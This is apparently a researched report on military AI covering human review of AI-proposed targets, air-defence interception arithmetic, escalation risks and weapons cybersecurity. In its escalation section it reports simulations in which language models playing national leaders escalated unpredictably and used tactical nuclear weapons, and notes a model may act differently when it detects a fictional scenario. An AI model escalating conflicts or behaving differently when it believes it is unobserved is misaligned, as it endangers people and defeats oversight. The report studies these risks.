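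Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as untested. Kahn and colleagues see this as appropriate trust, since testing should make a system more reliable. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could therefore make its officers less careful.

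Better design can help. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective measures make people check a machine's answer independently. The machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

### Eight minutes or 48 seconds

Suppose software proposes 300 targets a day, and five officers each spend eight hours checking them. Together they have 2,400 minutes, or eight minutes per target. If the software proposes ten times as many, they have 48 seconds for each.

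| Proposals a day | Time for each, with five officers | Officers needed to give each eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 min | 5 |
| 500 | 4 min 48 s | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2 min 24 s | 17 |
| 3,000 | 48 s | 50 |

In eight minutes an officer can open the latest satellite image, check its date and compare the site with a public map. In 48 seconds the officer can do little more than read the software's summary. If two officers had to check every target separately, the time available for each check would halve.

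The lower rows are plausible. After three weeks of the Iran war, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor. The number of proposed targets may have been higher, since officers presumably rejected some. Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed them. Much of the checking for fixed sites can happen before a war, but it has to be repeated if the information is old.

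Fifty officers is few for a military that can strike hundreds of targets a day, so a 48-second review would result as much from staffing choices as from fast software. Finding people with the right skills may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

### Britain's plans

Britain is building a "Digital Targeting Web", a set of systems that will link sensors, commanders and weapons so that the armed forces can find and attack targets faster. The first parts are due in 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets six challenges for industry, one of which includes "making decisions faster". Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* describes a related programme in which the British Army has contracted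 26 companies to develop AI for the "Decide" stage of targeting.

The ministry promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against such weapons, calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The policy may not cover decision-support systems, since they do not attack anything themselves. Even if it does, it sets no minimum review time and does not specify what evidence an officer must see.

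### Measuring control

Armies could measure whether approval amounts to control, and much of the data should be easy to collect because officers work on screens. The simplest measure is time per decision, but an average would obscure the very quick approvals, since an officer might spend 20 minutes on one difficult building and five seconds on each of the next 50. An army should instead report how many approvals took less than a minute, and how often officers opened the underlying images or intelligence before approving.

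Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If officers reject almost nothing, the software may be very accurate or the officers may not be checking its proposals. An independent estimate of the software's error rate would help show which. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the error rate alleged for Lavender, and officers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are correct, 90 of the 990 approved targets, or about 9%, will be wrong.

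**Seeded errors** directly test how well officers check targets, as staged emergencies would test missile-defence crews. Testers add false targets to a realistic list, with a safeguard that stops any order from reaching a weapon, and count how many the officers catch. Some false targets should resemble Minab, with a record that lists a building as a base and a recent image that shows a playground. Testers should also count the genuine targets that officers reject. Officers should get the same time per target as they would in wartime, even if that is 48 seconds.

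Reviewers may perform well but make little difference if commanders can ignore them. Armies should therefore also record how often commanders approve a target despite a warning that the intelligence is old, and which commanders did so.

Finally, somebody has to find out what each strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. By early July, four months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy attack. One US official said that the separate investigation had replaced it, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from that investigation while its forces were still choosing targets in Iran.

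## Can air defences stop attackers that need no operator?

Air defences can stop most drones and missiles that fly without an operator, but attackers can often build these weapons faster than defenders can build the missiles that stop them. Many of the weapons are simple. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia builds under the name Geran, flies to coordinates loaded before launch. Because people choose its target, it is not an autonomous weapon, but like a weapon that selects its own target, it has no pilot's radio link for the defender to cut.

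### What a defender loses when the radio link disappears

A remotely piloted drone transmits video, so defenders can detect the signal, jam it, and sometimes trace the pilot. None of this works against drones like the Molniyas without antennas that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. It doesn't work against fibre-optic drones either, though the Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist's warning that the cable reduces a Molniya's range and the size of the warhead it can carry.

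Jamming satellite navigation still helps a little. According to StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026), it can disrupt a Shahed near its target, but the drone falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. Inertial navigation is less accurate but cannot be jammed. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images do not need satellites either.

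The defender can also hide the target, deceive the drone's sensors or destroy the drone. Smoke or camouflage may hide a tank from a camera, and a heated dummy may attract a drone that homes in on warm engines. These methods do not protect a power station from a drone programmed with its coordinates, so the defender has to shoot that drone down.

To stop an attacker that needs no operator, the defender must find it with radar, microphones or cameras. Low-flying drones are hard to see on radars built to watch the upper sky. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, suggests that this difficulty helped Iran hit several American radar sites in 2026.

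### Missiles, guns, drones, lasers and microwaves

The main weapons differ most in range and cost. The figures below are approximate, and those for lasers and microwaves come mostly from governments and manufacturers.

| Weapon | Range | Cost per shot | Shots available | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile (PAC-3 MSE) | Tens of km | $3.9 million | Up to 12 per launcher | Scarce and slow to build |
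| THAAD missile | About 200 km | $15 million | 8 per launcher | Works only against ballistic missiles |
| Anti-aircraft gun | 2–4 km | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per burst | Dozens of bursts | Protects a small area |
| Interceptor drone | About 25 km for Ukraine's Sting | $3,000–5,000 | One per drone | Needs good radar; struggles to catch jets |
| Laser | Up to about 10 km | A few dollars | Limited by power and cooling | Fog, rain and cloud; one target at a time |
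| High-power microwave | About 1 km | Less than a dollar | Limited by power and cooling | Very short range; may damage friendly electronics |

The Patriot price is a CSIS estimate reported by Small Wars Journal. The THAAD price comes from Fortune (2026), and the drone figures come from Air Force Times (2026).

A laser has to stay on one spot until it burns through. Suppose it can damage drones within 5 kilometres and needs seven seconds for each, including the time to turn to the next. A group of Shaheds flying at 50 metres per second would take 100 seconds to cross that distance, so the laser could stop 14 of them. If they flew at 150 metres per second, it could stop only four. Each shot costs almost nothing, but a large enough group can still overwhelm the laser.

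Microwaves can disable the electronics of several drones at once. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus said its Leonidas weapon had brought down 49 drones with a single pulse. But these were small drones on a test range, and manufacturers can shield a drone's electronics, although this adds weight.

### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose each interceptor destroys its target with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* interceptors fired at the same attacker destroys it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8, at least one of two interceptors succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. A defender who fires 200 interceptors at 100 attackers, two at each, should therefore expect about four attackers to get through. The chance of stopping all 100 is less than 2%.

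A defender with more time can do better by firing once, checking the result, and firing again only at the attackers that survive.

| Method against 100 attackers | Interceptors used, on average | Attackers that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One shot each | 100 | 20 |
| Two shots each, fired together | 200 | 4 |
| One shot, then a second at each survivor | 120 | 4 |
| Three shots each, fired together | 300 | 0.8 |

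Checking between shots saves 80 interceptors, but against a fast missile there may be no time for it.

Once the defender runs short of interceptors, the number of attackers that get through rises much faster than the size of the attack. A defender with 200 interceptors can fire two at each of 100 attackers, and about four get through. If 200 attack, the defender can fire only one at each, and about 40 get through. If 300 attack, about 40 survive a shot and another 100 face none, so about 140 get through, 35 times as many as when 100 attacked.

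Outsiders often cannot work out *p*, even after a battle. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* estimates that in Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel, American and Israeli forces used 30 interceptors to stop 15 missiles above the atmosphere. The defenders may have fired one interceptor at each missile and missed half the time, or fired two at each and stopped every missile they aimed at.

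### When all the shots fail together

The calculation is too optimistic if one fault can make every shot miss. Suppose that on one day in ten something disables the whole defence, such as a destroyed radar or a software error like the one at Dhahran. On the other nine days each shot succeeds 89% of the time, so the average success rate per shot is still 80%. Two shots then stop an attacker 89% of the time on average, rather than 96%. About one of the 100 attackers typically gets through on a day when the defence is working, but all 100 get through when it is disabled.

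Extra interceptors hardly help, because no number of them can raise the average above 90%. The defender would do better to add a second radar of a different type, or guns that do not depend on the first radar.

Iran appears to have understood this. Cicurel reports that its strikes damaged radars and communications at seven American military sites. They hit a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar and a radar in Jordan of the kind that guides THAAD. The United States has received only 13 THAAD radars, according to Small Wars Journal. Ukraine's communications have a similar weakness. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services exposed the country's reliance on them.

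### What each interception costs

Estimates of a Shahed's price run from $35,000 to more than $100,000. At the lowest estimate, 100 of them cost $3.5 million. Firing two Patriot missiles at each would cost $780 million, more than 200 times as much.

Interceptor drones reverse the comparison. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has put their average success rate at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media. At a more cautious 60%, a defender who could launch up to four drones at each Shahed, sending another only after a miss, would use about 162 drones against 100 Shaheds and let two or three through. At $4,000 each, the drones would cost about $650,000.

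That success rate may overstate how effective interceptor drones are. According to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. Many of the other flights may never have found a target. Even if every flight used up an interceptor, each kill would have cost $13,000 to $21,000, which is still less than the price of a Shahed.

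A commander cannot decide whether to fire on price alone. One Iranian strike on the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain caused about $200 million of damage, according to a Pentagon assessment that Cicurel cites, so spending $8 million to prevent it would have been well worth it. The more serious problem with using Patriots against cheap drones is that the interceptors may run out before ballistic missiles arrive, and few other weapons can stop those.

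### What the interception rates show

Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, combined slow drones with missiles, and the Israeli military said it and its partners had stopped 99% of them. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles. Newser reported that Israel's military acknowledged an overall interception rate of about 86%, down from 90–95% at first.

In the 2026 war Iran fired on more than a dozen countries. By late March it had launched roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones, and Cicurel estimates that the defenders stopped over 90% of them. Drones scored more than 180 hits, twice as many as ballistic missiles, but Iran launched more than twice as many drones, so about 5% of the drones and 6% of the missiles hit something. The drones' advantage was that Iran could afford so many and could launch them from pickup trucks, which are hard to find.

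The overall rate also does not show a decline over Israel. In the first two weeks, 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas, but the hit rate averaged about 27% between 13 and 22 March. More than half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs, and Israel chose not to shoot at some of those bombs to save interceptors.

Several organisations track Russia's attacks on Ukraine, mostly using Ukrainian air force reports. Unmanned Airspace quotes longer-term figures from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and a bulletin by the Conflict Intelligence Team (2026) includes the Shahed Tracker project's count. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports the air force's separate estimates for propeller and jet drones. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch,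 2026) gives the military's interception rate for that model in October 2026.

| Period | Weapons | Share stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Long-range drones | 98% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| October 2025 | Long-range drones | 80% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| October 2025 | Ballistic missiles | 15% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| May 2026 | Long-range drones | 92% | Shahed Tracker |
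| August 2026 | Long-range drones | 83% | Shahed Tracker |
| Summer 2026 | Propeller drones | 90–95% | Ukrainian air force |
| Summer 2026 | Jet drones | About 60% | Ukrainian air force |
| October 2026 | Geran-4 jet drones | Nearly 60% | Ukrainian General Staff |

Ukraine recovered in early 2026 as interceptor drones became common, and Russia responded with jet-powered drones. A Sting interceptor flies at about 300 kilometres per hour and can catch a Shahed flying at 180, but it cannot catch a faster jet drone from behind. In August, jets made up about 56% of Russia's long-range drones. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reports that a third of jet drones evaded interception in October, which is slightly better for Ukraine than the General Staff's figure for the Geran-4.

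These counts are not fully consistent. If Ukraine stopped 60% of the jets and 90–95% of the rest in August, its overall rate should have been about 74%, not 83%. The air force's estimates may cover a different period, or the two counts may treat decoys differently.

Counting decoys can make an interception rate considerably higher than the rate for strike drones alone. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine stopped 80.2% of drones in December, which would leave about 1,016 that got through. If all of those carried warheads, Ukraine stopped only 67% of the strike drones.

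All these figures come from governments at war or from analysts who rely on those governments. Defenders want to reassure their citizens, but they also have a reason to publicise failures when they ask allies for more interceptors.

### The interceptor shortage

The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 of the Navy's SM-3s in the 12-day war of June 2025, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) quotes CSIS's figure of $28.7 million for the cost of an SM-3.

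The 2026 war used far more interceptors. CSIS estimates that the United States began the war with 2,330 of the latest Patriot missiles and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 in 39 days. By late July it had 759 to 827 left, and its THAAD stock had fallen from 452 interceptors to between 234 and 278, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Cicurel estimates that Bahrain may have used 87% of its Patriots by late March, while Saudi Arabia may have used only 10% of its interceptors. Some countries could therefore run out while others had plenty.

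The shortage has spread to Europe. In August an American defence official told the Associated Press that interceptor stocks there were "beyond critical" (PBS News, *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war*, 2026). Ukraine also depends on Patriots against Russian ballistic missiles.

Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that factories make about 650 of the latest Patriot missiles a year and that half go to allies. At that rate, the United States would need three to four years to replace what it fired in those 39 days. The manufacturer plans to raise output to 2,000 a year, but the missiles in the 2027 budget request will not start to arrive until May 2029. More autonomy would not solve this problem, because software that fires faster also uses up missiles faster. Software that chose the cheapest adequate weapon for each target would help more.

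### Who decides to fire in the newest defences?

Ukraine's interceptor drones rely on human pilots. Radar or microphones detect the attacker, and a pilot then steers the interceptor into it or detonates a charge beside it. A Ukrainian commander known as Phoenix told Military Times for a March article that pilots "mostly operate manually" because AI features sometimes fail.

Interceptors are becoming more automated. The Octopus, which Ukraine developed with Britain, uses image recognition for terminal guidance, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026). 24 Канал reported in June that a Ukrainian developer had automated 95% of an interception, from launch to impact. This figure does not show whether a person decides to attack, because the remaining 5% could include a person's approval. Pilots can also fly interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, according to Militarnyi's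 *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026*. This makes their work safer and lets one crew cover several areas, but it requires a good data link.

Europe is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a network of drone defences, with initial capacity by the end of 2026 and full operation a year later. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the "drone wall" planned for the eastern border has met political and technical obstacles. Poland and Romania have meanwhile begun to adopt Merops, an American interceptor drone used in Ukraine. A border defence would also miss drones launched from inside Europe. In August 2026 German authorities found a drone carrying explosives beside a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport, an attack that German ministers attribute to Russia. Automatic fire would be far riskier around an airport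 than over a battlefield because of the civilian aircraft nearby.

The American Golden Dome programme is still mostly a plan. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to protect leaders from a surprise attack and the country from smaller hostile states. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology. The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion over 10 years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fulfilled the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates probably differ largely because the two systems are meant to stop different attacks.

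The most disputed component is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due in 2027. In November the deputy director said that temporary government funding was not slowing the programme, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

Golden Dome's interceptor satellites would put more pressure on human control than any other part of the programme. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, and an interceptor needs much of that time to reach the missile. Most satellites will be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes a large fleet. A person might have less than a minute to decide whether a launch was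 an attack, a test or a space mission. Officials could authorise automatic fire in advance during a crisis, but it is unclear what rule the Pentagon would adopt.

### How two defences could start a fight

The "flash wars" that the Future of Life Institute warns about could begin with a small accident. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. A navigation fault sends one side's drone towards the other's ship, and the ship's gun destroys it automatically. If the ship's software is also allowed to fire at whatever launched the drone, it attacks the drone's mother ship, whose own system fires back. A battle has then started without anyone ordering it, even though both navies followed their rules.

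The dangerous step in this example is the automatic attack on the mother ship. If the software may destroy only incoming weapons, the incident ends with the loss of one drone, and the two governments have time to talk. Automatic interception is therefore much less likely to cause escalation than automatic retaliation, provided that the defence does not mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. The United States, an ally, did not retaliate, but a rival might have.

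The early evidence on escalation comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. They ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve, so a crisis could make accidents more likely. They warned that machines may be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempt to calm things down. Because this was a single game, it can show how escalation might happen but cannot measure how often it would.

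Newer studies have mostly tested language models as national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries, and all five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. These results are a good reason not to let a language model choose a country's response to an attack. They are much weaker evidence about a missile defence that fires according to fixed limits on speed and height. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that the crisis is fictional.

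Automated systems already react to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. An exchange's automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall. Rival armed forces have no shared exchange to impose a pause, but each could build a pause into its own systems by requiring a person to approve any attack on a launcher, ship or base.

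### Does defence need full autonomy?

Full autonomy would take away a supervisor's power to stop the defence. The case for full autonomy depends on how many attackers get through because a person was too slow or lost contact with the weapon.

Faster drones can cut the time that Ukrainian gun crews have to react from about a minute to six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). A person supervising the gun would not have to aim it in that time. Software could aim and fire at anything within agreed limits on speed and height, while a commander who had already checked for friendly aircraft watched the whole sector and could stop the firing.

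Approving each shot becomes difficult in a large attack. If each approval takes 15 seconds, approving one shot at each of 100 drones takes 25 minutes of work. Three people could approve the shots if the drones arrived over ten minutes, but it would take 13 people if they arrived within two. An attack that fast would give an army a good reason to let people supervise groups of interceptions instead of approving every one, but it would not show that the army needed to remove their power to stop the weapons.

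Ukraine could collect the most useful evidence by recording why each attacker got through. The radar may have missed it, the crew may have had no interceptor, the shot may have missed, a person may have decided too late, or a data link may have failed. Only late decisions and failed data links would support more autonomy. Phoenix said in March that his unit needed better radar, and the shortages in the Gulf and Europe also suggest that slow decisions are not the main problem.

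Defenders could then use real attacks to repeat the comparison suggested for Patriot crews, in which operators approve every shot, can only veto shots, or let the machine fire without intervening. They would need about 700 attackers for each method to detect a difference between 10% and 15% getting through. Russia sends several thousand drones a month, which is enough, but the trial should cover many nights because a jammed radar or a snowstorm could distort the results of a single attack.

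Full autonomy would be necessary only if it stopped substantially more attackers than human-controlled defences could after their radars, staffing and data links had been fixed. The most plausible case is an interceptor that loses contact before anyone has given it a target. Even then, a commander could limit it to a small area closed to crewed aircraft and make it land or destroy itself after a few minutes.

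## Can these weapons be protected against hacking, jamming and deception?

Engineers can make it very hard for an enemy to take over a weapon's radio link or flight software. They have no comparable protection for the model that recognises targets, and no radio signal is certain to get through jamming. In the United States, which has published an unusual amount about its own weaknesses, many weapons have also lacked basic protections that engineers have understood for decades.

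A security flaw can do more damage than an ordinary malfunction because every copy of the weapon has it, so an enemy who finds the flaw may be able to stop or misdirect a whole fleet. The main points of attack are the command link, satellite navigation, the on-board software, the supply chain and the recognition model.

### The command link

In 2009 American forces in Iraq found hours of video from their own Predator drones on militants' laptops. The drones had sent the video unencrypted, and the militants had recorded it with a commercial program that cost about $26. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Nothing suggested that the militants could steer the drones, but the video could have shown them which places the Americans were watching. As late as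 2012, Wired reported that only 30% to 50% of American Predators and Reapers fully encrypted their transmissions.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Encryption would have protected the video. Commands also need authentication, because an enemy can sometimes alter or replay a message without being able to read it. The operator's radio uses a secret key to calculate a short number, called a tag, from each command and a running message count. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the tags differ or if it has already received a message with that count. If the tag is 64 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

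An enemy is more likely to steal a cryptographic key than to guess the tag that authenticates a message. Armies can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each drone its own key that expires after the mission. But strict authentication can also reject friendly forces whose equipment fails, such as the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

Neither encryption nor authentication prevents jamming. A radio that hops between frequencies or sends a narrow beam forces the enemy to use more power or get closer, but a strong enough jammer can still block it. Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon will do when it receives no signal.

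### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An enemy can spoof the receiver by sending imitation signals with false timing. An error of one microsecond changes the apparent distance to a satellite by about 300 metres, the distance light travels in that time. The format of the basic civilian GPS signal is public and the signal carries no proof of origin, so a simple receiver cannot distinguish a good imitation from a real signal.

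The best-known alleged case is the loss of an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that Iran captured nearly intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then sent it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. One reason to doubt the Iranian account is that the military's encrypted GPS signals are much harder to imitate, but neither government has released flight data that could settle the dispute.

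In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that a drone with a civilian receiver could be spoofed by sending false signals to a small hovering helicopter from several hundred metres away. The helicopter's software calculated that the aircraft was rising and made it descend until a safety pilot took over.

Ukraine now misdirects attack drones on a much larger scale. After one night in November 2024, its air force reported that it had lost track of 95 of 188 Russian drones, mostly because of electronic interference, and that five more had flown towards Belarus. Some of the drones were probably decoys, and the count does not separate jamming from spoofing. Misdirecting drones is also risky because nobody can be sure where the warheads will land.

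There are several countermeasures:

- **Protected signals.** Military GPS signals follow a pattern that depends on a secret key. An enemy without the key can't generate a matching signal, though it may be able to record and rebroadcast a real one.
- **Directional antennas.** An antenna with several elements can combine what they receive so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out. In principle, an antenna with four elements can cancel three jammers in different directions.
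- **Inertial navigation.** Sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the movements, but small errors accumulate.
- **Visual navigation.** Stored images of the ground can replace satellites, except in fog or darkness, or over fresh snow or open water.

Encryption alone did not protect the Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by military GPS, from jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but that the share fell to 6% within about six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming.

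Inertial navigation works best for short gaps. If a cheap sensor misreads acceleration by a thousandth of the force of gravity, the position error will be about 18 metres after one minute but almost 1.8 kilometres after ten, because it grows with the square of the time. The error could be tolerable for a shell that flies for a minute, but not for a drone that searches for half an hour.

Combining these methods lets the computer check them against each other. If a drone's satellite position shifts 500 metres in a second but its inertial sensors measure only 20 metres of movement, the computer can ignore the satellite signal. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to detect, because the inertial estimate might have drifted as far on its own. If the ground is visible, the computer can then compare it with the stored images to determine which position is right.

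### On-board software

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found flaws in nearly all the weapons they tested during development, and that these flaws could defeat the weapons' missions. The testers mostly used simple tools. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programmes still used default passwords that anyone could look up online, and one system sent passwords unencrypted between its own components.

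Crews and developers often failed to act on warnings. One team of testers worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. In one programme, the developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information than a real enemy would have. Officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, replied that the extra information made up for the testers' lack of time. The NSA's reply seems right, because a typical test lasted days or weeks, and one team got only 41 hours, while a determined enemy could spend years. The tests do not show how vulnerable today's arsenal is, because GAO does not name the weapons and developers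 may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

Later reviews found uneven progress. Testing had increased by 2021, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO recommended guidance on writing such requirements. The Army issued its guidance in 2022, but the Navy does not expect to finish its version, which will also cover the Marine Corps, until the end of the 2028 budget year.

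Signing a weapon's software prevents a common attack in which someone replaces the software with an altered version. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The weapon stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When the weapon starts, it recalculates the fingerprint and runs the software only if the signature matches.

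A digital signature shows who released the software and that nobody has altered it since. The software may still have flaws, and the signature is worthless if an enemy steals the signing key. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

Tamper protection makes it harder to learn from a captured weapon. A protected chip stores the encryption keys, decrypts the software only while the weapon is running, and erases the keys if it detects someone opening it. A well-equipped laboratory may still extract some information. But even simple encryption would have hidden the target list that investigators read from an unencrypted module in the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, and an enemy with such a list knows what to disguise.

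### The networks that weapons depend on

An enemy may be able to misdirect a weapon without breaking into it, by changing the orders or maps it receives. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in an internal memo that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access to the prototype and that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. One outside application contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be assessed.

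The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing such weaknesses. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer on repairs. Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found flaws in its own platform. Finding such problems in a prototype is much better than finding them in combat, but access controls and activity logs are too basic to leave until later.

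By August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously. During an exercise, monitoring tools noticed unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Connection problems also cut some soldiers off from parts of the system, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The scanning and automatic isolation are real improvements, but the evidence for them comes from the Army's own account, and no independent test has shown whether the serious risk in the memo is gone. Meanwhile the Army is expanding the system. In June it chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026).

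Missile defence has a similar gap. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists cyberattack among the five main challenges for the network of American radars, interceptors and command centres. Testers have attacked individual radars and the command software, but nobody has rigorously tested the whole network in realistic conditions. Such a test matters because a false track that looks harmless at one radar may still cause a battery elsewhere to fire.

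### What DARPA proved about a helicopter

The best evidence that strong protection is possible comes from a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2012. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The engineers relied on formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software meets its specification. It works roughly like this:

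1. Engineers write a specification that defines exactly what the program must do, or must never do.
2. They describe the program's behaviour in the same mathematical language.
3. They prove that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification.
4. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

Many break-ins use a message too long for the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can replace the program's instructions with the attacker's. A tester can try a thousand messages and miss the one that triggers this, whereas a proof of memory safety covers messages of every length and content.

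*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA hired professional attackers, known as a red team. The team first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

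The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that the software never uses memory it should not, drops every message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team again received all the source code and design documents, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio in six weeks.

Replacing all of a helicopter's software would have been impractical, so the engineers isolated the parts they had not verified. They used seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs in separate compartments. Researchers had already proved that seL4, if configured correctly, stops a program in one compartment from interfering with programs in another. One compartment of the mission computer held the software essential to security, including communications with the ground. The other held the ordinary Linux operating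 system and a camera program.

This time the red team received full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if its first break-in had already succeeded. In another six weeks, it could not get out of the compartment or disrupt either vehicle's flight. It also attacked from inside the quadcopter in mid-air. The attack destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

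In the last stage, engineers added a verified geofence, software that overrides other programs to keep a vehicle inside an approved area. They then simulated two attacks, one by a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malware and one through a camera that arrived with malware already installed. Neither could make the helicopter leave its area. In February 2017 it flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, while a safety pilot left the controls alone. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later hijacked a conventional quadcopter through its camera but failed to take over a verified one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

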